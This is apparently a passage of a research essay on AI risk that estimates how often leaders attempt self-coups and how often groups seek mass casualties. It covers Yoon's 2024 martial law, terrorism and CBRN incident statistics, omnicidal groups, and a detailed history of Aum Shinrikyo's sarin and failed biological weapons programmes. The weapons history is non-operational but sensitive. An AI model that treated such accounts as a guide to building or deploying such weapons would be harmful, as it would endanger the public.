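Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television in South Korea, a rich country that has been a stable democracy since the late 1980s. The coup lists suggest that coups are very unlikely in such countries. Yoon said that the opposition parties, which controlled parliament, contained "anti-state forces" that sympathised with North Korea. The military decree that followed banned all political activity, including parliament's, and put the press under military control.

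South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. Soldiers arrived at the parliament by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber, while troops and police blocked the building. According to *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026), he also tried to have political opponents arrested, including the leader of the main opposition party and the leader of his own party, Han Dong-hoon.

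The plan failed within six hours. Citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances against the soldiers, and enough lawmakers got through the blockade to hold a vote. All 190 members present voted to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn.

Yoon had built very little support within his own government. He called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several of them, including the prime minister, later testified that he had told them his decision without asking for their views. He left out nine others or told them too late. Planning with a small group makes a secret easier to keep, but most of the people a president needs then learn of the plan when the public does.

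The soldiers had enough force to clear the parliament chamber but did not use it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. In Singh's terms, Yoon lost control of what everybody expected. His broadcast announced that the army was in charge, but live television then showed the whole country, including the soldiers, that parliament was still working, which would not have stopped obedient machines from clearing the chamber.

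The criminal cases were still going on in the summer of 2026:

- In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Kim Yong-hyun, his former defence minister, received 30 years, and four other former military and police officials received between 3 and 18 years. Yoon has appealed.
- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, the first of his cases to reach it. It covered his treatment of the cabinet, a false martial law document that he later destroyed, and his use of presidential guards to resist arrest. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* traces its path from five years in January to seven on appeal in April.
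- Another court gave him 30 years for sending drones into North Korea in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes the charge, which is that he wanted to raise tensions and so justify martial law at home. His lawyers say that the flights answered the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons that North Korea had sent south. He has appealed against this sentence too.

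The presiding judge in the insurrection trial concluded that Yoon meant to paralyse the National Assembly for a considerable time, based on the wording of the decree and the attempted arrests. Yoon denies this and maintains that he acted "solely for the sake of the nation" (The Straits Times, *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*). Both accounts could be partly true, since a leader can sincerely believe that the country needs him to be free of parliament.

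Yoon's attempt fits Goldsmith's definition of a self-coup, though it came two years after Goldsmith's list ends. Yoon was not trying to evade a term limit, since his single five-year term had more than two years left. V-Dem's episodes barely reflect it. Nord and colleagues date the end of South Korea's last decline to 2023, the year before the attempt, and still class the country as a liberal democracy. That is reasonable for a measure of how democratic a country is, but a president who sends soldiers into parliament reveals as much about his motives whether he succeeds or fails.

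### A rate per leader

Because a country has one leader at a time, a country-year roughly equals a leader-year (one leader in office for one year). The rates below use approximate denominators, as before. The V-Dem row uses the 105 episodes of decline that Nord and colleagues report for the past 25 years.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Leader-years | Attempts per 100 leader-years |
|---|---|---|---|
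| Self-coups that Goldsmith confirmed, 1950–2022 | 147 | 11,300 | 1.3 |
| The same, with his doubtful cases | 237 | 11,300 | 2.1 |
| V-Dem episodes of decline, past 25 years | 105 | 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Efforts to evade a term limit, 2000–2018 | 60 | 2,000 | 3.0 |

The term-limit row covers only countries that have such limits, and the V-Dem row includes declines that no leader planned. Even so, the rates under the strictest and loosest definitions of an attempt differ by a little over a factor of two, which is fairly close given how much the definitions vary.

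The rates vary much more when counted per leader. If leaders stay for five years on average, about one in fifteen attempts a self-coup, or one in ten if doubtful cases are included. Among presidents who reach a term limit, about one in four tries to get round it, though Versteeg and colleagues' own figures are one in three overall and one in two outside the strongest democracies. These presidents have already kept power for years, so they are probably more ambitious or more secure than the average leader.

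The rate must be much lower in the strongest democracies, probably below one in ten. If about half of the presidents in other countries made nearly all of the 60 attempts, there were about 120 presidents in those countries. That leaves between 60 and 115 term expiries in the strongest democracies, with only a handful of attempts.

The United States record alone is too short to be of much use. Five presidents have reached the two-term limit since it took effect in 1951, and none made a formal attempt to stay. If each had had a 45% chance of trying, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did.

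## How many groups and individuals have tried to kill people on a mass scale?

Researchers can estimate how often people attempt mass murder only by counting the known attacks and plots and dividing by the number of people who might have been responsible. They have no list of people who could have killed thousands and chose not to, whereas Versteeg and colleagues could count the presidents who reached a term limit and left without trying to stay.

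Terrorism in general is the easiest place to start, although most terrorists do not want to kill as many people as possible.

### How common is terrorism?

Rose Hadshar estimated the rate of terrorist attacks from 2010 to 2019 by dividing the average yearly number in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database by population. Her estimate was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and about one for every 3 million in a group of Western countries (the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

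On average, there have been more than 10,000 terrorist attacks a year worldwide and about 300 a year in Western countries. If a different person carried out each Western attack, and each person had sixty adult years in which to do it, about one Westerner in 50,000 would become a terrorist. The true share could be lower, because some groups carry out many attacks, or higher, because some attacks involve several people.

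Hadshar also calculated rates for particular groups:

| Group | Attacks a year per million members |
|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | about 60 |
| Northern Irish unionists | low tens |
| Radical Muslims in Britain and the US | low tens |
| All US Muslims | 1.7 |
| World average | 1.4 |
| All British Muslims, the British right, the British left, the US radical right, vegans in both countries | below 1 |
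| Western average | 0.3 |
| The US radical left, US opponents of abortion, environmentalists in both countries | below 0.1 |

"Radical" here describes people who told pollsters that political violence is sometimes justified or, in the case of Muslim respondents, that suicide bombing is. Even these people were hardly ever violent, with one attack a year for every 50,000 of them.

Hadshar warns against treating these figures as a ranking. She picked the groups she knew most about, and some of the estimates of their size come from a single survey. The denominators also aren't comparable. A moderate Muslim may be less willing to endorse suicide bombing than a moderate Democrat is to say that violence against a government can be justified. If so, the "radical Muslim" group contains only the more extreme people, which inflates its rate. Northern Ireland's nationalists may also be too small a denominator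 for attacks by a movement with supporters across the whole island. Attacks by unknown perpetrators cannot count towards any group, which lowers the rates.

Still, the highest rate is more than 600 times the lowest, and these problems can't account for a gap that large. How inclined people are to commit terrorism depends heavily on where they live and what conflicts they have lived through, so one decade's average may be a poor guide to the next. Hadshar adds that if richer and more stable countries get dangerous technology first, the Western rate is the better starting point.

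All these rates greatly overestimate how many people want to commit mass murder. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Groups such as the Irish Republican Army and al-Qaeda have political goals that they could not achieve if everyone were dead. Hadshar concludes that attacks intended to wipe out humanity must be far rarer than terrorism in general, though she does not find the figures reassuring in a world of 8 billion people.

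### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism

Someone who hoped to kill many thousands of people would probably consider chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. START, the Maryland research centre behind the Global Terrorism Database, covers ideologically motivated CBRN incidents in its *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database*. The database includes attacks, failed attempts, plots and even "proto-plots", so it may list a conversation that came to nothing.

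Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, put the total at 517 events between 1990 and 2017. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, gives 593 for the period from 1990 to 2024. Part of the increase comes from older cases that START had missed. Very few of these events killed anybody:

| Type of event, 1990–2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| All events, including plots | 593 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 |
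| Attacks that apparently caused CBRN injuries | 159 |
| Attacks known to have caused CBRN deaths | 65 |
| Attacks and attempts with a biological agent | 28 |

Of the 284 incidents, 65 (23%) were fatal attacks, although Binder gives the share as 31.3%. The number of deaths is unknown in another 28. The known death toll is 546 over 35 years, or about 16 a year. An earlier edition gave 980 deaths up to 2020, perhaps because it included people killed by explosives or bullets in the same incidents. Both totals are much smaller than the death toll of nearly 3,000 from al-Qaeda's attacks with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001.

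Most of the 284 attacks were not attempts at mass murder. Opponents of abortion carried out 22 of them, often using butyric acid, a foul-smelling liquid that makes a clinic unusable. At least 122, or 43%, took place during an insurgency. Insurgents mostly used chemicals as one more weapon against their opponents, and Binder complains that analysts have confused this with terrorism for decades.

Far fewer groups have chosen to use these weapons than there have been attacks, because a few organisations account for most of the peaks. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was behind the peak in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch was behind the one in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, was behind the one from 2014 to 2017. The number of attacks has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. All the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia.

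Biological attacks matter most for the argument about AI because a contagious disease can kill people whom the attacker never meets. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison produced by living things. Toxins don't spread from person to person, and neither does anthrax, one of the most common biological agents in earlier editions of the data. So there is almost no record of terrorists trying to start a pandemic.

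The best-known biological attack of this century was probably the work of one insider. In 2001, letters containing anthrax made 22 people in the United States ill and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, but he killed himself before he could stand trial. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

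### Criminals and abandoned plots

People without any ideology also use these weapons. START's separate list of 541 identifiable individuals who used or tried to use CBRN weapons from 1932 to 2024 includes 178 criminals with no political or religious cause. Twelve people who acted alone killed five or more victims each, 203 in total. All twelve were ordinary criminals, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Together they killed more than a third as many people as all the ideological attackers since 1990, though the two counts cover different periods. Binder and his colleagues also began a list of purely criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with 71 events and at least 64 deaths. Some of the largest casualty counts came from ignorance or indifference rather than a wish to kill.

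*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998) also catalogues criminals and terrorists together, covering the illicit use of biological agents since 1900. Many of the entries are allegations, and Carus tried to separate the cases that ended in convictions from the rest. Powell and Thyne had the same difficulty with alleged coups. Governments can exaggerate poison plots as easily as coup plots, and poisoners may falsely claim to have biological agents.

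Abandoned plots are more informative about motive. START identified 32, of which 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. A couple living in Britain planned to use ricin, a plant toxin, in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 switched from a chemical attack to a bomb on an aircraft, then went back to chemicals when the bombing failed. These people wanted to kill, but they cared more about whether a weapon worked than what kind it was. Many successful bombers may have first considered a chemical or biological attack without anyone finding out.

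Education might show whether the 541 individuals could have learned to do more, but it is known for only 148 of them. Of those, 105 had at least some university education. That fits Amodei's point that known terrorists tend to be fairly well educated, but newspapers may give more coverage to poisoners with degrees. Binder concludes that the people who try to use these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

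START uses only public sources, so its coverage depends on how open each country is. About a fifth of the events occurred in the United States, where court records are relatively easy to obtain. Chinese authorities reported 24 events in 35 years, and 22 were attributed to one group in 1998. As with coups, a short list from a closed country is weak evidence that little happened there.

### Why would anyone want to destroy humanity?

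Only a small minority of terrorists have wanted to go further and destroy civilisation or the human species. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) defines existential terrorism as violence by non-state actors that aims at human extinction, a global collapse of civilisation, or a practical equivalent of either. This includes mass murder that would not normally count as terrorism, since many definitions require the attacker to be sending a message to an audience, and killing everyone would leave no audience.

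They discuss three beliefs that could lead a group to want this:

- Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. It is common among apocalyptic sects, many of whose members expect to survive the destruction. Most such believers are content to wait for the end, and only those who think they must bring it about themselves are dangerous.
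- Extreme environmentalism holds that humanity, or at least industrial civilisation, has to go so that the rest of nature can flourish.
- Strong negative utilitarianism is the view that the only moral goal is to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this seems to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder", since the dead cannot suffer.

The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), classifies people who want to kill on a mass scale by their goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global or apocalyptic war, or causing human extinction. People with very different beliefs can share a goal, and people with the same belief can have different goals. One environmentalist might be satisfied with the end of industry, for example, while another might want everyone dead.

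Goals also affect which weapons would be useful. The American group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few chosen people, so it needed the planet to remain habitable. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres 2016) makes a similar point about the American bomber Ted Kaczynski, who wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out. Someone like him would have no use for a weapon that destroyed the whole environment.

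The following table lists the main documented cases, including some in which nobody attacked anyone.

| Actor | Stated aim | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, Chicago, 1972 | Kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few | Two students and a few recruits | Recruits informed the authorities, who arrested the founders before anyone was hurt |
| The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, Arkansas, to 1985 | Hasten the Second Coming through an apocalyptic race war | An armed commune | The FBI besieged the commune and found poison intended for city water supplies |
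| Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", United States, 1978–1995 | Destroy industrial civilisation | One | His bombs killed 3 people and injured 23; he received a life sentence |
| Gaia Liberation Front, from about 1990 | Rid the planet of humans | Unknown | It published a manifesto and has no known attacks |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1995 | Start an apocalyptic war | Thousands | It killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway |
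| Heaven's Gate, California, 1997 | Leave the Earth before its "recycling" | 39 | All 39 killed themselves and harmed nobody else |
| Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, Colorado, 1999 | Harris wrote that he wanted to kill mankind | Two | They killed 13 people at Columbine High School, then themselves |
| James Lee, Maryland, 2010 | Stop humans from having children | One | He took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices, and police shot him dead |
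| Guy Bartkus, Palm Springs, 2025 | End life in order to end suffering | One, with an alleged supplier | He died bombing a fertility clinic and injured four others |

RISE is the most clearly omnicidal of these cases, because its founders wanted nearly everyone dead and had begun to act on it. Kaczynski was far more active, but he did not aim for human extinction or expect his own bombs to bring down industrial society. Judging by its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front did want extinction, but it apparently never acted on that goal. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die, but he never attacked anyone.

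Whether to include a person like Harris depends on how seriously one takes a teenager's diary. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a "doomsday button" that anyone could press, and guesses that Harris and Klebold would have pressed it and that Lee and Kaczynski probably would have. Torres also asks what would happen if somebody like Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who demolished much of his town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004, had a grudge against the whole of civilisation. Heemeyer's grudge was about a zoning dispute, and he killed only himself. His case shows that angry people can be very destructive, but it is weak evidence of how many would want to destroy the world.

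Apocalyptic groups require the same judgement. In *Agential Risks*, Torres cites Islamic State as an example of a movement that advocates something close to omnicide, because its members believed they were fighting the final battle before the end of the world. Four months later, Torres wrote that a weapon of total destruction would interfere with Islamic State's plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. Both descriptions have some support, since a group can preach about the end of the world while collecting taxes and governing cities, but anyone counting omnicidal groups has to decide whether to include Islamic State.

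Anyone who deliberately causes human extinction must be willing to die as well as to kill everyone else. In 2016 Torres found no notable group that was willing to do both. Heaven's Gate wanted to die but did not want to kill outsiders, and Aum expected its own members to survive the war. The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people in Uganda in 2000 after a prophecy of the end of the world failed. It killed far more people than any group in the table, but the victims were its own followers.

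Bartkus came closer to combining them. He was drawn to "efilism", the belief that life is a mistake because it involves suffering, and he died in his own attack. As recently as 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that no violent non-state actor had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. Efilism is not quite the same doctrine, but it shares the concern with suffering and the conclusion that life should not continue. One man with a conventional bomb is little evidence of a trend, but someone has now acted on a motive that had been discussed in philosophy.

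### Could terrorists succeed?

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term, although it is possible in theory. Their reasons have more to do with ability than with motive.

They think that among 8 billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But one person acting alone would find this very hard to do, and a group needs a belief that all its members share. People may join an ordinary terrorist group because of family ties, romance or a taste for excitement, but those are poor reasons for helping to kill everyone. Few ideologies justify extermination, so probably few groups are willing to try it.

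Such a group would then need a weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only direct means of extinction plausibly within terrorists' reach, because organisms multiply and can spread by themselves. But a disease that could kill everyone would have to overcome natural barriers as well as medicine and public health, and experts disagree about how soon biotechnology might make that possible. Terrorists could not plausibly get enough nuclear weapons of their own, so they would have to provoke a war between states that already have them, perhaps by staging an attack and blaming a rival. That would depend on leaders reacting exactly as the plotters hoped.

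Sabotage would take less skill. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, a sympathiser inside the space agency might kill everyone by delaying the mission to deflect it. This only works when a catastrophe is already approaching, and disrupting a climate summit today would only postpone the meeting. Terrorists could also increase the danger by accident, for example if governments responded to a biological attack by restricting the research needed to stop the next pandemic.

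In terms of the five factors, Kallenborn and Ackerman's confidence rests on a small N (few people have the capability) and a small S (attempts would probably fail), and does not depend on W, the share who want to do it, being zero. They list AI among the advances that could considerably lower the barriers. They also consider terrorists who control an artificial superintelligence, and say the danger would depend on whether building one required a huge data centre or only a laptop. Their conclusion therefore gives little reassurance about a world in which AI has already supplied the capability.

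Some researchers count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, and Kallenborn and Ackerman say that including it would undoubtedly increase the number of potential perpetrators. They think Hitler and Stalin would very probably have sought to rule the world if they'd had the means, and that a future terrorist leader or an erratic technology billionaire might do the same. This agrees with the claim that power is a more common motive than mass killing, though they argue from famous examples and do not count cases.

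The two dangers are also connected. After a terrorist attack, a government might introduce mass surveillance out of real concern for safety, and a later ruler could use it to control everyone. Or a would-be dictator could use the attack as an excuse to take more power, as the Nazis did when they suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933. An attack that killed a few hundred people could do much of its harm by helping someone else seize power.

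### A count since 1945

Any count of mass-casualty actors depends on where the line is drawn. Suppose it includes only non-state groups and individuals who aimed to kill thousands of people at once, or more, and took practical steps towards doing so. At least six have met this test since 1945:

- Nakam, a group of about 50 Holocaust survivors, planned to kill six million Germans in revenge by poisoning city water supplies. The British detained its leader in late 1945, and the group poisoned bread for German prisoners instead, making more than 2,000 of them ill.
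- RISE planned to kill nearly everyone in 1972.
- The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord had its stock of poison in the 1980s.
- Ramzi Yousef and his accomplices bombed the World Trade Center in New York in 1993 and killed six people. He later told investigators that he had hoped to topple one tower onto the other and kill as many as 250,000.
- Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the 1990s.
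- Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 and also sought unconventional weapons.

That is about one every 13 years. Roughly eight billion people have been adults at some point since 1945, so if each group had a single instigator, fewer than one adult in a billion has led such an attempt. Only RISE had a stated plan to kill nearly everybody. Aum may have had one too, but researchers disagree about its aims.

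With so few cases, chance makes the rate very uncertain. If mass-casualty actors appear randomly at a steady average rate, six in 80 years is compatible with anything from one every 6 years to one every 36. A single omnicidal group in the same period is compatible with anything from one every 14 years to one every 3,000.

The count also depends on how many deaths a perpetrator must have intended. If intending to kill hundreds were enough, many bombers and hijackers would qualify, as would Harris and Klebold, whose bombs at Columbine failed to explode but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Islamic State is hard to classify because it killed thousands of civilians over several years while governing territory, which makes it look partly like a state. Including militias that massacre civilians in wars would make the list much longer.

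The six cases are also only the ones that became public. Police may have stopped others without announcing it, particularly in secretive countries, and a loner who gave up after a few weeks would leave little trace. The true number is therefore at least six and could easily be two or three times higher.

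## What did Aum Shinrikyo want, and what stopped it?

Of the six groups, Aum Shinrikyo left the fullest record of trying to kill on a vast scale with unconventional weapons. It had money and trained scientists, and the police mostly left it alone for years. Its leader also wanted to rule Japan, so the case does not fit neatly under either power-seekers or mass murderers.

The most detailed account of the cult's weapons is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his co-authors interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed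 people. The former leaders may have misremembered events nearly two decades old or played down their own part, but tests on samples that the police had kept support some of what they said.

### From yoga studio to armed cult

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara was predicting an apocalypse as early as 1985. At first he taught that he and his followers could avert it. Later he said it was inevitable and only they would survive, and eventually that they should bring it about.

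The cult had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts the worldwide total at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and the cult's assets at over $1 billion. Both estimates are rough. Far fewer members gave up their jobs and families to live in its communes.

Aum first killed to hide an accident. In late 1988 a follower drowned during a ritual, and Asahara, who feared official attention, had the body secretly burned. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult a few months later, members killed him. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The police did not solve the Sakamoto murders until 1995.

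About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle committed most of the violent crimes. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks each crime made the next one easier and leaving harder, since anyone who left was already a criminal. Ordinary members who staffed the weapons buildings often seem not to have known what they were helping to make.

Aum's history weakens Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument that such groups are probably rare because all their members must share the same extreme belief. Aum's members joined a religious movement that was then peaceful, and Asahara later changed its purpose and told only a few of them.

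### The 1990 election and the first attacks

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. They spent about $7 million and won no seats, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. Danzig and colleagues say he had seen the election as a chance to control Japanese politics without attacking society, and took the defeat as a sign to go ahead with destruction. Aum had already murdered four people who threatened it, but after the defeat it began to attack strangers.

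Within months, members were driving trucks around the Tokyo area and spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Their targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two US naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice.

That autumn the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum's leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

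Aum resumed its biological weapons work in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim, and this time concentrated on anthrax. In 1993 members sprayed it from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. As far as is known, the spraying harmed no one, like Aum's earlier attempts. Aum was also developing chemical weapons, and it increasingly relied on them.

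### Matsumoto and Tokyo

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released the nerve agent sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, to try to kill judges who were hearing a case against the group. Seven people died soon after, and the gas harmed more than 500 others. An eighth victim died in 2008. Her husband had called for help, and the police at first suspected him of the attack.

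In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near Aum's main compound, and the cult destroyed its stock. By March its leaders knew that a police raid was close, so they had a new batch made in a hurry. On the morning of 20 March, five members boarded trains on three subway lines that meet beneath Tokyo's government district and used umbrellas to pierce plastic bags of sarin.

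Danzig and colleagues report 13 dead and about 6,000 treated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* repeats the US State Department's count of 12 dead and about 6,000 who sought medical attention. The most recent count is 14 dead, because one victim died of her injuries in 2020. The number of injured is much less certain than the number of dead, since many of those who went to hospital were frightened but not seriously poisoned.

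The police raided Aum's properties two days later and arrested Asahara in May. In February 2004 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to death for crimes that killed 27 people, including the Sakamoto family and the victims in Matsumoto and Tokyo. Japan hanged him and six of his followers on 6 July 2018, and six more later that month. Danzig and his co-authors said they were particularly indebted to one of the thirteen, a doctor named Tomomasa Nakagawa, for his help with their research.

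### Why the chemists did better than the biologists

The same leader ran both programmes with the same money, but the chemical weapons killed about twenty people and the biological ones killed nobody. Some of the difference comes from the technology. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the launch of the study in 2011 that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can work from written instructions.

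The people in charge also mattered. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, and he had little practical experience with bacteria. Masami Tsuchiya, who made the sarin, was a capable chemist working in his own field. But Endo ranked higher. Aum organised itself into "ministries" like a government's, and Danzig and colleagues found that this hierarchy kept Endo in his post through years of failure while Tsuchiya had little say.

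Asahara's followers also had little reason to tell him the truth. According to CNAS, Danzig said that the cult's leaders overstated their progress to please Asahara. In 1990 the cult tested its supposed toxin on mice, which stayed healthy, and then sprayed large amounts of it around Tokyo anyway. An ordinary laboratory would have stopped the project after that result. Rosenau (2001) similarly argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the atmosphere of a cult works against sound scientific judgement.

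Aum's leaders were afraid that suppliers could identify them after an attack, so they avoided the normal scientific sources and kept the work among trusted members, few of whom had the right skills. Bleek thinks the programme most likely failed because Aum never had a dangerous form of either organism. He adds that it would probably have failed even if Aum had, because the members were also bad at each of the later stages, including spreading the material and avoiding infection themselves.

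They were also impatient and easily distracted. While the biological work was failing, members visited the Tesla archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. It also took an interest in plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. It was similarly impatient when it produced hundreds of tonnes of liquid before anyone had shown that the liquid was poisonous.

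The police missed Aum's weapons for five years, even though, according to Lawfare, they had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons. No Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. But fear of the police badly damaged Aum's weapons programmes. It led the cult to dismantle its facilities in 1990 and, a few months before the subway attack, to destroy a stock of purer sarin that would probably have killed many more people if used in the attack. The threat of a raid also prompted the subway attack, which Aum hoped would throw the investigation off course.

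### Power or mass death?

Asahara expected an apocalyptic war, came to want to start one, and had plans for what would follow. Kallenborn and Ackerman say he saw himself emerging from the apocalypse as a new Christ. The court that sentenced him to death found that he had fantasised about ruling Japan as its king in the name of salvation. Aum's ministries, which copied those of the state, look like preparation for ruling Japan.

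Weaker evidence suggests a more direct plan to take over. John Sopko and Alan Edelman, who investigated Aum for a US Senate subcommittee, reported in 1995 that the cult had planned to assault Japan's government leaders. Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account, says Aum intended one of its early sprayings to kill the government so that Asahara could take its place, and that he waited on a distant island with over a thousand followers while his team carried it out. Parliament and the palace would be natural targets for such a plan, while an airport and American naval bases make more sense for someone trying to start a war.

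None of this explains the sarin attacks very well. In Matsumoto the cult wanted to get rid of judges, and in Tokyo it wanted to disrupt a police investigation. The attacks that killed people were mainly efforts to protect Aum, and the ones that best fit the apocalyptic plan failed completely. Judging Aum's aims by its victims would therefore be misleading. Asahara said little that was coherent at his trial, so evidence of those aims comes mostly from sermons and from followers who had reason to blame him.

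Still, the evidence that he wanted both power and mass death is strong, which makes Aum hard to classify when comparing the two motives. It could be classed by its goal as a power-seeking group that chose mass murder as its method, or by its method as a mass-casualty actor, as in the count of six. Powell and Thyne would leave it off their list of coups even if it had attacked the cabinet, because its members were not soldiers or state insiders.

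Danzig's finding about the election makes the problem worse. If Asahara turned to mass killing because he could not win power peacefully, then some potential mass murderers are frustrated power-seekers, and under the argument's first premise, people who want more power are common. The second premise, that very few people want mass death, would then cover only those who want it for its own sake, and not those who would accept it as a way to rule.

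People who make that change must be very rare, though. Thousands of candidates lose elections every year, and Asahara is the only one known to have responded by trying to bring about the apocalypse. It is unclear what he would have done with obedient AI. If he could have used it to take over Japan directly, he might have had less reason to kill on a vast scale. But he might have done both, since by then he taught that only his followers deserved to survive.

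### Does Aum show that such groups fail?

People often conclude that mass-casualty terrorism must be very hard if even Aum couldn't do it. Rosenau drew roughly this conclusion about biological weapons. Asahara reached a version of it himself when he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Later events give the lesson some support. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted in the 1990s that terrorists would cause mass casualties with CBRN weapons within five or ten years. The low death toll START recorded shows how wrong they were. But the prediction could have failed because few groups tried, and that would not show how often a determined group fails.

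Aum's record supports only a limited version of the lesson. The cult failed with biological weapons and did far less harm with chemical ones than it hoped, but it made a nerve agent and killed people with it in two attacks. Bleek attributes the biological failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a better-run group might make fewer mistakes. Aum also kept going after every failure. Fox News summarized the Danzig study as a warning that even seemingly marginal groups can succeed with persistence and luck.

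### Would cheap expertise have been enough?

The opposite lesson is that Aum lacked only skill, so a similar group with easy access to expert advice would succeed. The best evidence for this is the contrast between Endo and Tsuchiya, who worked for the same leader in the same secretive organisation. Tsuchiya knew his subject and produced a working weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 also fit. If the FBI was right about who sent them, the sender had the experience Aum lacked, and his anthrax killed people.

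Both comparisons are confounded. Tsuchiya's task was also easier than Endo's, so nobody can say how much of his success came from his ability. The letter-writer had much more than advice, including years of practice and proper equipment in a government laboratory.

Aum had to choose between keeping its secret and recruiting experts. An AI adviser of the kind Amodei fears would have spared it that choice, because the cult could have asked the AI its questions without recruiting anyone. This assumes that the company running the AI would neither have blocked the questions nor reported them.

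Advice would have done less about the other problems. Aum gave an able chemist little influence and ignored mouse tests showing that its toxin didn't work. A leader who punishes bad news can ignore an AI's warnings too. Advice would not have removed the fear of the police that made the cult destroy its best stock, and it might not have supplied the hands-on skill that Danzig thought was essential.

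As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attack needs four things to go right, and a group like Aum has a 30% chance with each. If the four are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If easier access to expertise raises two of the chances to 90%, the attack succeeds about 7% of the time, and if it raises all four, about 66%. A large improvement in knowledge can therefore make a group about nine times as likely to succeed and still leave it likely to fail, if it is just as bad at everything else.

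### How much can one case prove?

Aum's many attempts with biological weapons are closer to a single trial than to many separate ones, because the same few people, under the same leader, made similar mistakes each time. Even if 95% of groups like Aum succeeded, a randomly chosen group would fail one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the programme's failure cannot rule out any success rate up to 95%.

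The Aum case is better evidence for two narrower claims. It shows that money and determination are not enough by themselves, because Aum had plenty of both. It also shows, more firmly than a list of plots and threats can, that a group can want mass death enough to pursue it for years. At the launch of his study, Danzig compared the danger from such groups to "Russian roulette". Most pulls of the trigger do nothing, and someone who has seen only one or two knows little about how many chambers are loaded.

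## Do these records show what people want, or only what they had the chance to do?

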